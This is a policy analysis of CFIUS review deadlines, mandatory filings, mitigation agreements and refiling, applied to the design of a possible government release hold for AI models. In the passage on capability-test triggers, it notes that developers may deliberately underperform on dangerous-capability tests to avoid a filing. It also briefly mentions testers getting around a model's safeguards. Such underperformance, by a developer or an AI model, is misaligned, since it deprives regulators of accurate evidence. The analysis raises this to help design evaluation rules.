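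The deadline, rather than the difficulty of the case, seems to determine when a review ends. A pension fund's purchase of a garden-lamp maker should take less work than the sale of the Air Force's only supplier of a sensor. If difficulty set the pace, the simple reviews would end sooner and pull the average well below 45 days. Agencies may leave easy files until last, or they may gain nothing by signing early. The intelligence analysis can take 30 days, which explains part of the wait but not why so few cases close in the two weeks after that.

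Investigations vary more in length. The median of 91 days means that at least half of them ran to the normal limit or beyond it. But the average is eight days lower, so some must have closed well before the limit. Perhaps in those cases a single agency needed another week or two, and nobody had a reason to keep the case open once that agency was satisfied.

In 2018, FIRRMA extended the CFIUS review period from 30 days to 45. The share of notices that went to investigation fell from 73 percent in 2017 to 49 percent in 2019, the first full year under the new limit. This fits the idea that CFIUS had been opening investigations simply because it had run out of time. But the share was also low in 2016, at 46 percent under the old limit, and it rose to between 55 and 57 percent from 2022 to 2025 with no change in the deadline. The mix of cases also matters. By then, more companies were using declarations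 for simple deals, which would leave harder ones among the notices.

So the deadlines probably determine how long the easier cases take. The data cannot show whether a 30-day review would be just as good, because CFIUS publishes how long its reviews took but not how much work it did or what it missed.

For companies, the process takes longer than the statutory timeline. Parties should expect a notice to add three and a half to five months to a deal, according to the law firm Dechert's guide, *2026 FDI and National Security Review*. That estimate includes preparing the filing and discussing it with CFIUS before acceptance, which the 45-day count excludes.

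### How shutdowns stop the clock

When Congress fails to fund the government, Section 721 tolls the deadlines for CFIUS, which means that the count stops and resumes when the money returns. Three funding lapses affected notices filed in 2025:

- From October 1 to November 12, 2025, funding lapsed across the government.
- From January 31 to February 3, 2026, it lapsed at the Treasury and several other member agencies.
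- From February 14 to April 30, 2026, it lapsed at parts of the Department of Homeland Security.

CFIUS says the funding lapses paused its deadlines for a total of more than 120 days. About 76 of those came during the last lapse, when only parts of one member department had lost funding. The committee's other members could keep working, but the deadlines stopped in every case.

The published averages exclude these days. Suppose CFIUS accepted a notice on September 30, 2025, and cleared the deal on the last day of the review. The annual report would count 45 days, but the parties would have waited 88. The lapses also delayed acceptance of new notices, and the average acceptance times exclude those days too. The figures therefore fairly measure how CFIUS performed when it had funding, but understate how long companies waited that winter.

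Tolling applies only to the government's deadlines. HSF Kramer reminded clients that parties with a mandatory filing still had to file at least 30 days before closing, and that companies under mitigation agreements still had to obey them. The firm also suggested filing new cases during the shutdown to keep a place in line, and expected a slow restart afterward. The President's 15 days also seem to keep running, because the tolling clause covers the subsection on reviews and investigations, and the President's deadline is in a different subsection.

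### What an AI release hold would have to specify

A release hold with a clock like this would first need a clear starting event. The CFIUS clock starts when Treasury accepts a complete notice, and an AI rule would need its own definition of a complete submission. That might include working access to the model, the developer's own test results and a description of the safeguards. One office would have to confirm by a deadline that the submission was complete. The rule would also have to define which changes to the model are material enough to restart the clock. A model could stay in review indefinitely if every late adjustment restarted it, but a developer could submit one model and release another if the rule ignored all changes.

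The rule would have to set the length of each stage, list any models that always get the longer examination, and specify whether one agency's concern could trigger that examination. It would also have to name the official who could grant an extension and the one who would make the final decision. If the time limits worked as they do at CFIUS, most reviews would take the full time allowed, so the first limit would effectively be the waiting time for an ordinary model.

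An AI rule also needs to specify when a lapse in funding stops the clock, which is known as tolling. Homeland Security is one of the three departments in charge of the AI review. Under the CFIUS rule, the lapse in its funding would have extended a 30-day hold that began on February 13, 2026, to 106 days. An AI rule could instead stop the clock only when the agency testing the model had lost its funding, or provide money for the work in advance.

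In writing the rule, Congress would also have to decide whether developers must wait for a decision and whether they may release a model if the deadline passes without one. CFIUS can let a voluntary filer close a deal during review because it can suspend the deal, impose conditions afterward or ask the President to order a sale. No such remedy exists once an open-weight model is released, so a hold on such a model would do little unless it bound the developer from the first day of review. If developers could release a model after a missed deadline, a slow agency might let a dangerous one out by default. Requiring them to keep waiting would leave the government under little pressure to meet the deadline, and developers would bear the losses from every late decision.

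## Mandatory declarations for export-controlled technology

Before 2018, no company had to tell CFIUS about a deal. FIRRMA required a filing for certain purchases by investors in which a foreign government has a substantial interest. It also allowed CFIUS to require filings, by regulation, for deals involving *critical technologies*. These are mostly items whose export American law already restricts, including weapons parts, some nuclear equipment, and certain toxins. Regulators writing an AI rule would also have to decide which developers must file and which may do so voluntarily.

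### The pilot program and its list of industries

CFIUS used its optional power first. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Determination and Temporary Provisions Pertaining to a Pilot Program* (2018) required filings for some critical technology deals from November 10, 2018, less than three months after FIRRMA became law. The department did not wait for public comments, arguing that a delay would let hostile investors rush to buy technology. It exempted no country, partly because investors of concern were getting better at hiding behind companies in other countries.

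The program covered 27 industries, identified by the codes government statisticians use to classify businesses. They included the manufacture of aircraft, ball bearings, computer storage devices, semiconductors and telephone equipment, according to *Treasury Creates CFIUS Pilot Program and Releases Interim Regulations*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. A deal fell under the program if the American company made or developed a critical technology and either used it in one of those industries or designed it specifically for one.

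The industry list was a crude measure of risk. A company that made a controlled item for general sale could be exempt from filing, even if firms in listed industries bought the item, because it had not designed the item for them. During the pilot, a company in a listed industry had to file regardless of its buyer's country.

In May 2020, after more than a year of handling compulsory filings, the Treasury proposed dropping the list. Since October 15, 2020, the duty to file has depended on whether the American company would need US government permission to export its technology to the buyer. According to the proposal in the Federal Register, export licensing already takes account of the item, the user and the country. CFIUS could therefore use that analysis instead of maintaining its own list. In August 2026 the regulations still included two worked examples that apply the deleted list.

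### Applying the export test to one deal

Suppose the buyer of the Ohio sensor firm has its head office in a friendly country, and a state investment company from a rival country owns 30 percent of the buyer's voting shares. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory declarations* would take the parties through four steps:

1. They check whether the firm has any critical technology. Its best sensors are on the Commerce Department's export control list, so it does.
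2. They identify whose export status matters. This includes the buyer and anyone who holds at least 25 percent of the buyer's votes, so the state investment company counts.
3. They check whether sending the sensors to either company would require a license. They treat each one as the final user and go by its principal place of business. The friendly country needs no license, but the rival country does, and one is enough.
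4. They look for an exemption. None applies here.

The parties must therefore file, even though the firm could legally ship its sensors to the buyer without a license. The regulations give a similar example, in which a shareholder's stake of exactly 25 percent makes a filing mandatory. If the state investment company held only 20 percent, the export test would not require a filing, unless the rules added its stake to those of related investors. CFIUS could still review the deal.

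One commenter asked the Treasury to raise the 25 percent figure to 50. The Treasury refused because an investor with less than half the votes can still have significant influence over a company and its technology.

The fourth step is strict because only three of export law's many license exceptions remove the duty to file with CFIUS. License exceptions let companies ship controlled goods without applying for a license. One of the three covers many encryption products, which matters because a great deal of ordinary commercial software contains encryption. A company can classify some of these products itself, but for others it must send the Commerce Department a classification request and wait 30 days, even if it never intends to export anything.

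Export rules can also change between signing and closing. In its final rule, the Treasury said it expected parties to be able to anticipate the duty to file in most cases, but it accepted that some changes were outside their control. The parties therefore judge whether a technology is critical as of an early date, such as the signing of a binding agreement. If the government adds the firm's product to a control list a week later, that change does not require the parties to file.

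### When a foreign government holds a large stake

A filing is also mandatory when a foreign investor acquires at least 25 percent of the votes in certain American businesses and a single foreign state holds at least 49 percent of the votes in that investor. *Substantial interest*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, combines the votes held by a state's national and regional governments. The rule covers businesses with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, so it can apply where no export license would be needed. A few friendly governments are exempt.

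When a government owns part of an investor indirectly, the regulations treat a parent company as owning all of its subsidiary. Suppose a government owns 75 percent of a holding company, which owns 51 percent of the investor. The government's share counts as 75 percent and the parties must file, even though multiplying the two stakes gives about 38 percent, which is below the limit. If the holding company owned 49 percent and was not the investor's parent, the government's share would be 36.75 percent and this rule would not apply.

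In the Ohio case, the rival state's 30 percent stake is too low to trigger the government rule, so only the export test makes the filing mandatory.

CFIUS can waive the government rule for an investor that has cooperated with it before and can show that the foreign government does not direct its investments. CFIUS granted no waivers in 2025.

### The duty to file and the penalty for not filing

The parties must submit a declaration, or a full notice if they prefer, at least 30 days before they close the deal. They may close as soon as CFIUS clears the deal or replies that it cannot reach a conclusion from the declaration. If CFIUS rejects the filing or lets the parties withdraw it, they must wait until 30 days after refiling to close, unless the Treasury official who runs the process agrees in writing to an earlier date.

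The parties must tell CFIUS about the deal in advance, but they do not necessarily have to obtain clearance. The 30-day waiting period starts when they submit the declaration. In 2025, CFIUS took an average of almost seven days to accept a declaration and another 30 to answer it. Read literally, the rule would let some parties close about a week before they heard back, though without a safe harbor.

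The maximum penalty for failing to file is $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Penalties and damages* (2022) had set the fixed amount at $250,000, and a rule in the Federal Register (2024) raised it effective December 26, 2024. The increase mainly affects small deals. The maximum for an $80 million purchase is still $80 million, but the maximum for a $2 million investment in a start-up rose from $2 million to $5 million.

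CFIUS has been lenient about missed filings so far. None of the nine penalties described on its website, imposed between 2018 and 2024, was for failing to file. They were for false statements or breaches of security conditions and orders, and the largest was $60 million. When one company filed a mandatory declaration late for the first time and did no harm, CFIUS sent a letter recording the violation. CFIUS made two formal findings of failure to file in 2025, up from one in 2024, but issued no penalties of any kind that year, according to law firm Fenwick's analysis, *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Companies were also still reporting their own missed filings. Investors probably comply more because they will need to deal with CFIUS again, and a recorded violation can count against them later, than because they fear a fine.

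### How CFIUS answers declarations

CFIUS answered 139 of the 140 declarations submitted in 2025, and the parties withdrew the other. In 51 of the 140, the parties stated that filing was mandatory. That count excludes parties who met the requirement by filing a full notice instead.

| Answer | What the parties can do next | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deal cleared | Close with a safe harbor | 92 |
| Full notice requested | File a notice and begin a 45-day review | 36 |
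| Unable to conclude | Close without a safe harbor, or file a notice | 11 |
| CFIUS opens its own review | Take part in the review | 0 |

CFIUS has never opened its own review in response to a declaration. It has little need to, because it can ask for a notice. The standard for asking is low. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Committee actions*, CFIUS needs only reason to believe that the deal "may raise national security considerations".

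At first, CFIUS gave clear answers on a much smaller share of declarations. In 2018 and 2019, it cleared 37 of 114 declarations (32 percent) and left 39 percent undecided. From 2020 to 2025, it cleared 69 percent and left 8 percent undecided. CFIUS may have become better at using declarations, but the deals also changed. Before 2020, only a limited range of deals could use a declaration, whereas now any company with a simple deal can choose one.

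The share of declarations that led CFIUS to request a full notice rose from about 15 percent in 2024 to 26 percent in 2025. An average declaration took about 37 days from submission to answer in 2025. A notice that cleared in the first stage took about 50, including the time CFIUS needed to accept it. A successful declaration therefore saved about 13 days, but one that led to a request for a full notice added about 37, plus the time needed to write the notice.

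On these averages, a declaration saves time only if the chance of needing a notice afterward is below about 26 percent. In 2025, CFIUS sent about that share of declarations on to a full notice, and some of the 11 undecided cases may also have needed one. So the average filer saved little or no time. But a company with a simple deal is less likely than average to need a notice, and a five-page declaration is much cheaper to prepare.

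The Ohio buyer should file a notice instead of a declaration. Its purchase would almost certainly need an investigation, so the process would take about 95 days from submission. Filing a declaration first would raise the total to at least 132 days.

### Choosing a trigger for an AI filing

The export test is practical because a company can apply it before signing a deal and other agencies keep the control lists up to date. A mandatory AI filing would need a trigger with similar qualities, and there are four main candidates.

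| Trigger | Can a developer tell in advance? | How quickly does it go out of date? |
|---|---|---|
| Export classification | Yes, if a clear listing exists | Whenever export policy changes |
| Training compute | Yes, before training begins | Within a few years |
| Capability test | Only once there is a model to test | Slowly, if officials renew the test |
| Classified benchmark | Only by asking the government | Slowly, since officials can revise it in secret |

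**Export classification** is the closest match to the CFIUS rule, and the Commerce Department briefly had a suitable listing. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, of January 2025, put export controls on the weights, or trained parameters, of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would formally repeal the framework and told its staff not to enforce it. A filing duty tied to that listing would have lost its practical basis within four months. Until the repeal, developers would also have been unsure whether they had to file, because the CFIUS test depends on whether a license "would be required", and a rule can require one on paper while nobody enforces it.

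The listing also exempted open-weight models, and export law generally does not restrict material that its owner has published. The trigger would therefore miss the releases that are hardest to reverse. CFIUS also asks whether a license would be needed for a specific investor and its main shareholders, whereas a public release has users in nearly every country. Under that test, a model would either always need a license or never need one. The export controls of June 2026 gave even less warning, since they named two models that were already on sale.

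Training compute is the easiest trigger to predict because developers have to plan and pay for it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes a model carries systemic risk. Developers must notify regulators within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will.

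Computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, well below the American threshold. Many harmless models would also exceed the threshold as computing became cheaper. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, or train a small model on the answers of a large one. A compute threshold has much the same weakness as the pilot program's list of industries, which was easy to apply but only loosely connected to the risk.

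**Capability test.** A rule could instead require a filing when a model passes a published test of dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help. This comes closest to measuring the risk, and its definition of danger would stay useful as training methods changed. The test questions would need to be replaced regularly because models improve and answers leak into training data.

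But a developer cannot run the test until it has a model, which may be only weeks before the planned release. Results also depend on which tools the model may use and how hard the testers try. If a high score triggers a filing, a developer has a reason not to try hard, so the rule would have to specify the testing method and let the government repeat the test. The rule could also follow CFIUS by fixing the applicable version of the test on an early date, such as the start of training, so that later revisions would not apply to a finished model.

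Executive Order 14409 uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability for a voluntary review. Secrecy lets officials revise the benchmark without a long public process and prevents developers from training a model to score just below the threshold. It also keeps adversaries from learning which abilities worry the government most.

Those advantages matter less once filing is mandatory. Fining a developer for failing to file would be hard to justify if it was not allowed to see the threshold. The order also lacks a deadline, which could be modeled on the one in the encryption rules. A developer could submit its test results and treat the model as not requiring a filing if the government had not replied within 30 days. That would make the benchmark usable, though each developer would still have to plan for the 30-day wait.

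A combination would probably work better than any one of these triggers. A compute threshold could determine who must run a published capability test, and the test result could determine who must file. Congress could set the compute threshold fairly low, because crossing it would only require a developer to test its model. A low threshold would also take longer to go out of date. The burden would fall mainly on smaller developers, who would have to test models that turned out to be harmless. A specialized model trained with little computation could still go untested, so the government would need some power to ask for a filing when it learned of such a model.

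Penalties would also need a different basis. CFIUS can fine a company up to $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, but a model release has no purchase price. A $5 million maximum would mean little to a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. Congress could tie the maximum to training costs or the developer's revenue, so that the penalty would matter to a large company without ruining a small one.

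## Time outside the clock: consultation, conditions and refiling

The statutory timetable allows at most 120 days, but a CFIUS case can last much longer without anyone missing a deadline. The clock starts only when Treasury accepts a notice, and it starts over if the parties withdraw the notice and refile it. Parties usually refile because they are still negotiating conditions for the deal with the agencies when time runs out.

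### Before the clock starts

Preparing a notice takes a lot of work. The Ohio sensor firm would have to describe its cybersecurity plan and list its classified government contracts from the past five years and its other contracts with national security agencies from the past three. The buyer would have to identify its owners and explain whether it plans to close factories, move research abroad or drop product lines. If the deal is worth $750 million or more, the filing fee is $300,000.

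CFIUS encourages parties to send a draft before filing a formal notice. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Voluntary Notice Filing Instructions* call for the draft at least five business days before filing. Staff read it and ask for whatever is missing, and the parties revise it. The regulations do not limit the number of drafts.

CFIUS must also answer drafts within ten business days, the same limit as for formal notices, but again only if the parties stipulate, or formally concede, that it has authority over the deal. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, parties that stipulate this give up the right to dispute CFIUS's authority later, although CFIUS may still disagree with the stipulation. The Ohio buyer would lose nothing by stipulating, because its purchase is clearly covered. An investor taking a small stake with few rights might prefer to keep the option of disputing CFIUS's authority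 and risk a slower answer.

The ten-day limit applies to each response, not to the whole exchange. Staff who answer a draft with questions on the tenth day have met their deadline, and the next draft gives them another ten days.

In practice, staff answer faster than that. In 2025, CFIUS took an average of 5.35 business days to comment on a draft, counting drafts with and without a stipulation, and 3.44 to accept a formal notice. A notice that went through one draft therefore spent about nine business days with the government, on average, before its clock started. The parties' work probably accounts for most of the remaining time, though CFIUS does not report how many drafts a typical notice needs.

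Treasury added an even earlier point of contact in 2026. Debevoise's *CFIUS Modernization* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a "Consult with Us" form in the online filing system, where companies can ask a general question, discuss a specific deal or preview a filing. A company might learn that the agencies will worry about where it stores its data, and change the deal before filing. But it cannot rely on a reassuring answer, because the staff's answers are not binding and CFIUS does not give advisory opinions. There are no published figures on how long companies spend in these consultations.

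Two other changes are meant to save time. Since mid-2025, Treasury has been testing a Known Investor Program, which collects information from frequent investors before they have a deal to file. CFIUS has reportedly adopted an internal "shot clock" for escalating slow decisions. Debevoise warns that this clock does not appear in any public rule, so companies cannot enforce it.

### What a mitigation agreement contains

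A *mitigation agreement* is a set of binding conditions that the parties accept so that CFIUS can clear a deal. CFIUS can also impose conditions without the parties' agreement, but it usually negotiates them.

An agreement for the Ohio firm might contain conditions like those CFIUS used in 2025. Only authorized people could see the sensor designs, and the firm's computer network would stay separate from the buyer's. The factory would remain in the United States and keep supplying the Air Force for a fixed number of years. A government-approved security officer would work at the firm, and foreign visitors would need advance permission.

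A stricter version would use a proxy agreement, under which the buyer would own the firm and receive its profits, but someone acceptable to the government would exercise the buyer's voting rights. Kirkland & Ellis notes that CFIUS's report for 2025 was the first to list proxy agreements among its measures.

CFIUS cleared 15 notices with mitigation agreements in 2025, or about 7 percent of the total, and 16 in 2024. The 2024 rate was half that of the year before, according to Clifford Chance's *CFIUS Annual Report 2025 Key Takeaways* (2026). The firm links the low numbers to the Trump administration's policy of avoiding complex, long-term agreements. But parties abandoned seven deals over CFIUS's security concerns in 2025, up from four the year before. With numbers this small, it is hard to know whether CFIUS has become more relaxed about risk or more willing to see a deal fail.

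Companies have good reason to bargain over the wording, because the terms may bind them for years. CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions at the end of 2025 and had terminated only 23 during the year. A badly written clause on who may enter a laboratory could slow a company's research long after the deal closes.

### Why talks run past day 90

CFIUS has to analyze the risk before it can propose conditions, and the intelligence analysis alone may take until day 30. The agencies then have to agree on which risks matter and write terms that all of them can accept.

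Suppose the Ohio parties receive the first draft on day 60. They take a week to reply, and the agencies take two weeks to agree on an answer. The government's second draft arrives on day 81, leaving nine days for the parties to respond and for everyone to settle the remaining differences. The parties must also sign a final certification of the information they have supplied, and Treasury requests that certification several days before the end.

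In April 2024, the U.S. Treasury Department proposed a rule to speed up these talks. *Amendments to Penalty Provisions, Provision of Information, Negotiation of Mitigation Agreements* (2024) described negotiations in which the two sides exchange several drafts and companies sometimes take longer than is reasonable to respond. Some then withdraw and refile to get more time. Companies that have already closed their deal can be especially slow because they have no closing date to meet. The rule would normally give parties three business days to respond to each draft.

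Several commenters objected that three days was too short. They said the government often writes its first draft without fully understanding the business, so the company has to ask its engineers and managers what the terms would do. One warned that companies might accept conditions they had not properly analyzed. The final rule, published in the Federal Register in November 2024, dropped the automatic deadline. Instead, the Treasury official who runs the process may set a deadline of at least three business days in a particular case, and may reject the notice if the parties miss it.

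One commenter suggested a deadline for the government's proposals. Treasury replied that this was not feasible because CFIUS has to coordinate experts and staff across nine agencies. That is a real difficulty, but as a result only the parties can face a deadline for their drafts. If the agencies send their first proposal on day 80, the parties are unlikely to finish by day 90 even if they answer overnight.

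### How withdrawing and refiling works

Parties that need more time can withdraw their notice and file it again. The regulations set out the steps:

1. The parties ask Treasury in writing to let them withdraw the notice, and give their reasons. They can ask at any time before the case is over.
2. CFIUS decides whether to approve the request. Under the regulations, it ordinarily does.
3. CFIUS may set a date for refiling, require the parties to report on the deal in the meantime, and impose interim protections against risks it has already found.
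4. The parties file again. This counts as a new notice, so a new 45-day review begins when Treasury accepts it.

The parties can withdraw a notice only with CFIUS's approval, and CFIUS cannot withdraw it for them. No clock runs between the withdrawal and the acceptance of the new notice, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes withdrawal as a way to gain time for talks outside the statutory timeline. The regulations do not limit how many times parties may refile.

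The alternatives explain why both sides usually agree to refile. If the mitigation agreement in the Ohio case is only half finished on day 88, CFIUS cannot clear the deal, because its security concerns are unresolved. It could impose its own terms, which the firm might find unworkable, or refer the case to the President. The buyer does not want to risk a public prohibition that the courts will hardly review. The agencies may not want to ask the President to decide within 15 days on a deal they could settle in a month.

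When CFIUS concludes that no conditions would resolve its national security concerns, it typically recommends that the parties withdraw and commit to abandoning the deal, according to White & Case's *President Trump Blocks Acquisition of Lattice Semiconductor by Canyon Bridge*. Parties cannot escape review by withdrawing and then quietly closing the deal, because CFIUS tracks withdrawn deals and a member agency can file a notice itself.

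Refiling is much easier than getting the formal extension. The extension adds only 15 days and requires two senior signatures. Refiling adds up to 90 days, and the parties need only a letter and an approval that CFIUS ordinarily grants. In 2025, CFIUS extended eight investigations, while parties refiled 51 notices.

### How often parties refile

Parties withdrew 61 of the 207 notices filed in 2025. They refiled 51 of these, 37 in the same year and 14 in 2026. They abandoned the other ten deals, seven because of CFIUS's security concerns or proposed conditions and three for commercial reasons. CFIUS says most withdrawals came after it had told the parties that the deal posed a risk, and that the parties wanted more time to consider its proposed terms. Other parties refile because the deal has changed.

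| Year of notice | Notices | Investigations | Withdrawn after an investigation opened | Refiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 286 | 163 | 87 (53% of investigations) | 68 (24% of notices) |
| 2023 | 233 | 128 | 57 (45%) | 43 (18%) |
| 2024 | 209 | 116 | 49 (42%) | 42 (20%) |
| 2025 | 207 | 114 | 58 (51%) | 51 (25%) |

Refiling is more common among hard cases than among all notices. All but three of the 2025 withdrawals came after an investigation had opened, so about half of the investigations ended with the parties withdrawing their notice. Excluding the deals that parties abandoned, between 42 and 45 percent of investigated notices were refiled.

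Clifford Chance suggests that the rise in the refiling rate in 2025 may reflect the government shutdown, which left CFIUS with a backlog. The shutdown is a plausible cause but cannot be the whole explanation, because parties refiled almost as large a share of notices in 2022, when there was no shutdown.

A longer clock has not solved the problem either. In 2017, when CFIUS had 75 days for a review and investigation, parties withdrew 41 percent of the notices it investigated. FIRRMA added 15 days in 2018, and the figure fell to 27 percent in 2019 and 32 percent in 2020. It then rose to 55 percent in 2021 and has not dropped below 42 percent since. The extra days may have helped at first, or the cases in those two years may have been easier. Many negotiations still take longer than the 90 days now allowed.

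CFIUS counts each refiled notice separately, which makes hard cases look shorter. If the Ohio parties withdrew on day 90, refiled, and were cleared on day 40 of the second review, they would have waited at least 130 days. The annual report would count two notices, and the second would look like a simple case that cleared in the first stage. The average of 82.8 days for investigated cases is therefore an average per notice. The report does not give the average time from a deal's first notice to its final outcome.

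Counting repeat filings separately also distorts the ranking of countries. Chinese investors filed 33 notices in 2025, more than investors from any other country. When CFIUS counted each deal once, the top three were Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada. Canadian investors filed 15 notices, so China, which ranked below Canada, probably had no more than 15 separate deals. That would make more than half of the Chinese notices repeat filings.

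### Canyon Bridge and Lattice

Lattice Semiconductor, an Oregon company, makes programmable chips that reportedly have military uses. In November 2016 it agreed to sell itself for $1.3 billion to Canyon Bridge, a private equity fund whose only identified investor was reportedly owned by the Chinese government. Members of Congress soon urged the Treasury Secretary to reject the deal.

| Date | Event |
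|---|---|
| November 3, 2016 | The companies sign the merger agreement |
| December 2016 | They submit a notice to CFIUS |
| March 24, 2017 | Lattice reports that they have withdrawn and refiled it |
| June 9, 2017 | They agree to refile a second time |
| September 1, 2017 | Lattice discloses that CFIUS will recommend suspending or prohibiting the deal |
| September 13, 2017 | President Trump prohibits it, and the companies end the agreement |

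The law firm Akin Gump dates the first notice to December, based on the companies' securities filings. Baker and Roumeliotis (2017), in *China-backed fund in third bid for U.S. to approve chip deal*, date it to January. Both could be right if the companies submitted the notice in December and CFIUS accepted it in January. A January acceptance fits the timeline, because the two stages lasted 75 days at the time and the March announcement came 75 days after January 8.

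Lattice Semiconductor told investors in its *Form 8-K* (2017) that the first refiling would "allow more time for review and discussion with CFIUS". By then the companies had been through a review and an investigation. For the second refiling they also had to change their contract, because it allowed either side to walk away after August 1. They moved that date to September 30. Lattice Semiconductor disclosed in June that they had agreed to withdraw the notice only on the understanding that CFIUS would promptly start a new review. Without that understanding, they could have been left with no review deadline in force.

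The statute then allowed 90 days for all three stages, including the President's decision. This case took 248 days, counting from January 8. Three full rounds of review and investigation plus a presidential decision would take 240 days, so the companies used almost all the time that three notices allowed.

The extra rounds did not save the deal. CFIUS referred the case to the President because it could not agree with the companies on mitigation measures, according to Lattice Semiconductor (2017). The company thought its proposals were good, and it may have needed the extra rounds to develop them. But if the problem was the Chinese government's money, perhaps no conditions would have been enough, and CFIUS might have been able to tell Lattice so in March, almost six months sooner. The public record does not show when the agencies decided.

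The law firm Simpson Thacher (2017) saw the case as part of a growing trend toward longer CFIUS timetables, particularly for Chinese investors.

### Ant Financial and MoneyGram

In January 2017 Ant Financial, an affiliate of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, agreed to buy MoneyGram, a money transfer company in Texas. The deal was worth $1.2 billion by the time it collapsed. On January 2, 2018, the companies announced that they had failed to get CFIUS's approval (DW, *MoneyGram merger falls through*, 2018). CFIUS had reportedly rejected their proposals for reducing the security risk (Shearman & Sterling, *Ant Financial MoneyGram Deal Terminated*, 2018).

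MoneyGram and Ant Financial formally ended this deal themselves, and the President never prohibited it. *U.S. blocks MoneyGram sale to China's Ant Financial on national security concerns* (Roumeliotis, 2018) treated the outcome as a rejection by the government, which in practice it was. The 15-day period for a presidential decision, which would have been public, never began. The deal ended almost a year after signing, and the public did not learn which proposals CFIUS had considered or why it turned them down.

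### A calendar with one refiling

Under the current timetable, a case with one refiling at day 90 can take 195 days from the first acceptance to a presidential decision.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Treasury accepts the first notice |
| 45 | The review ends and an investigation begins |
| 90 | The parties withdraw and refile, and Treasury accepts the new notice at once |
| 135 | The second review ends and a second investigation begins |
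| 180 | CFIUS refers the case to the President |
| 195 | The President's time to decide runs out |

Each refiling can add as many as 90 days, so a case with *n* notices can last up to 90*n* + 15 days. A case with three notices, like Lattice, could now last up to 285 days.

These totals leave out several possible delays. If the parties spend six weeks preparing the first notice, a case with one refiling takes 237 days. The refiled notice is legally new, so each of the two investigations could have a 15-day extension, which would bring the total to 267 days. A funding lapse as long as the one in the fall of 2025 would add 43 days. The Ohio buyer could then wait 310 days, or more than ten months, even if officials met every deadline.

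Few cases will take that long. Many refiled cases should end well before day 180, because the agencies already know the deal and may need only a few more weeks to finish an agreement.

### Whether refiling defeats the deadline

The main defense of refiling is that it avoids needless prohibitions. A deal can be safe with the right conditions even if nobody has finished writing them by day 90. Under a strict limit, the agencies would have to clear a deal they still considered dangerous, impose terms that might not work, or ask the President to block the deal. Refiling is also voluntary, so a company that thinks the agencies are stalling can refuse and force a decision.

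Critics can answer that the buyer often has no real choice. If CFIUS tells the Ohio buyer on day 88 that it is not ready to clear the deal, the buyer will assume that refusing more time means a referral and probably a prohibition. Nearly any buyer would refile. CFIUS knows this, so it has less reason to finish by day 90. The deadline then becomes mainly the point at which the parties ask for more time, and the seller has to reassure its employees and customers for another three months.

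The 2025 figures partly support each side. Only two cases ended in a presidential prohibition, while 15 notices cleared with mitigation agreements, some of which may have needed a second round. But those agreements could account for at most 15 of the 37 notices that parties refiled that year. At least 22 must have ended some other way, such as clearance without an agreement, another withdrawal or abandonment. Some of those deals had probably changed, but in others the agencies may just have needed longer to decide that the deal was safe. CFIUS could settle much of this argument by publishing what happened to refiled deals.

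Refiling seems worth keeping when both sides have a draft agreement and a short list of disagreements. It is much harder to defend when the agencies have not yet told the parties what they want. The current rules treat both situations the same way.

### Could an AI developer refuse more time?

Under Executive Order 14409, a developer can legally refuse to extend a release hold, though it might fear export controls if it did.

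If Congress created a mandatory hold, the value of refusing would depend on what happened when the time ran out. If the developer could then release its model, refusing would give it leverage, because officials would have to act before the deadline or allow the release. A developer that had to wait for written clearance would gain nothing by refusing, since the hold would continue. If the law followed CFIUS and sent unresolved cases to the President, the developer would face the same choice as the Ohio buyer. It might be more willing to refuse, though, because the President would have to forbid an American company to sell its own product, and officials with a weak case might prefer not to ask for that.

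A developer would sometimes want the extra time. If testers found a way around a model's safeguards, the company could fix them and have the model tested again, much as Anthropic did further security work before Commerce lifted its export controls in June 2026. Without an extension, officials might have to block a model over a fault that would take two weeks to fix.

A useful rule would therefore limit extensions without banning them. Congress could allow one extension per model, of no more than 30 days, and only for a specific unfinished task such as testing a repaired safeguard. The developer would have to request it in writing and a senior official would have to sign it, as with the 15-day CFIUS extension. The agencies would also have to send their first proposed conditions by the middle of the original review. CFIUS declined to accept that deadline for itself, but without it officials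 could create the need for an extension by sending their terms late.

A model resubmitted with only minor changes should not qualify for a second extension. The government should also publish the total number of days from first submission to final decision. No rule can stop an official from hinting that a developer should ask for more time, but the written request could state who first suggested the extension. Congress could then see whether most extensions began with developers or with agencies.

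A firm limit would force officials to decide at the end of the extension with whatever evidence they had. If the legal standard for blocking a release were as low as the one for foreign investment, they would block some models that another month of testing could have cleared.

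## How several agencies reach one decision in CFIUS and Team Telecom

CFIUS members must agree on conditions before offering them to a company, and their discussions count against the same 90 days as the talks with the buyer. Nine agencies with different jobs study each deal. The Defense Department may worry about a weapons supplier while the U.S. Trade Representative worries about imports. Team Telecom, the committee that advises the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) on the security risks of foreign involvement in telecommunications, has three regular voting members, and two can overrule the third.

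### How a case moves through CFIUS

The Treasury runs each review with a co-lead agency, according to the Congressional Research Service. For the Ohio sensor firm, the co-lead would probably be the Defense Department. The co-lead negotiates any conditions and later checks that the companies obey them, so it has a reason to reject unenforceable terms.

Any other member may look into the deal, but it must question the companies through the co-lead or with the co-lead present. This saves the Ohio firm from answering nine sets of questions. The co-lead must also tell the Treasury before taking an important step, early enough for the other members to object.

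Under the U.S. Code, the Director of National Intelligence can provide basic threat information instead of the full 30-day threat analysis if the Director has analyzed every foreign party to the deal within the past 12 months. Many refiled deals should qualify, which leaves more of the second review for discussion. The Director may also report separately on how a deal would affect the intelligence agencies' operations, for instance if one of those agencies bought sensors from the Ohio firm.

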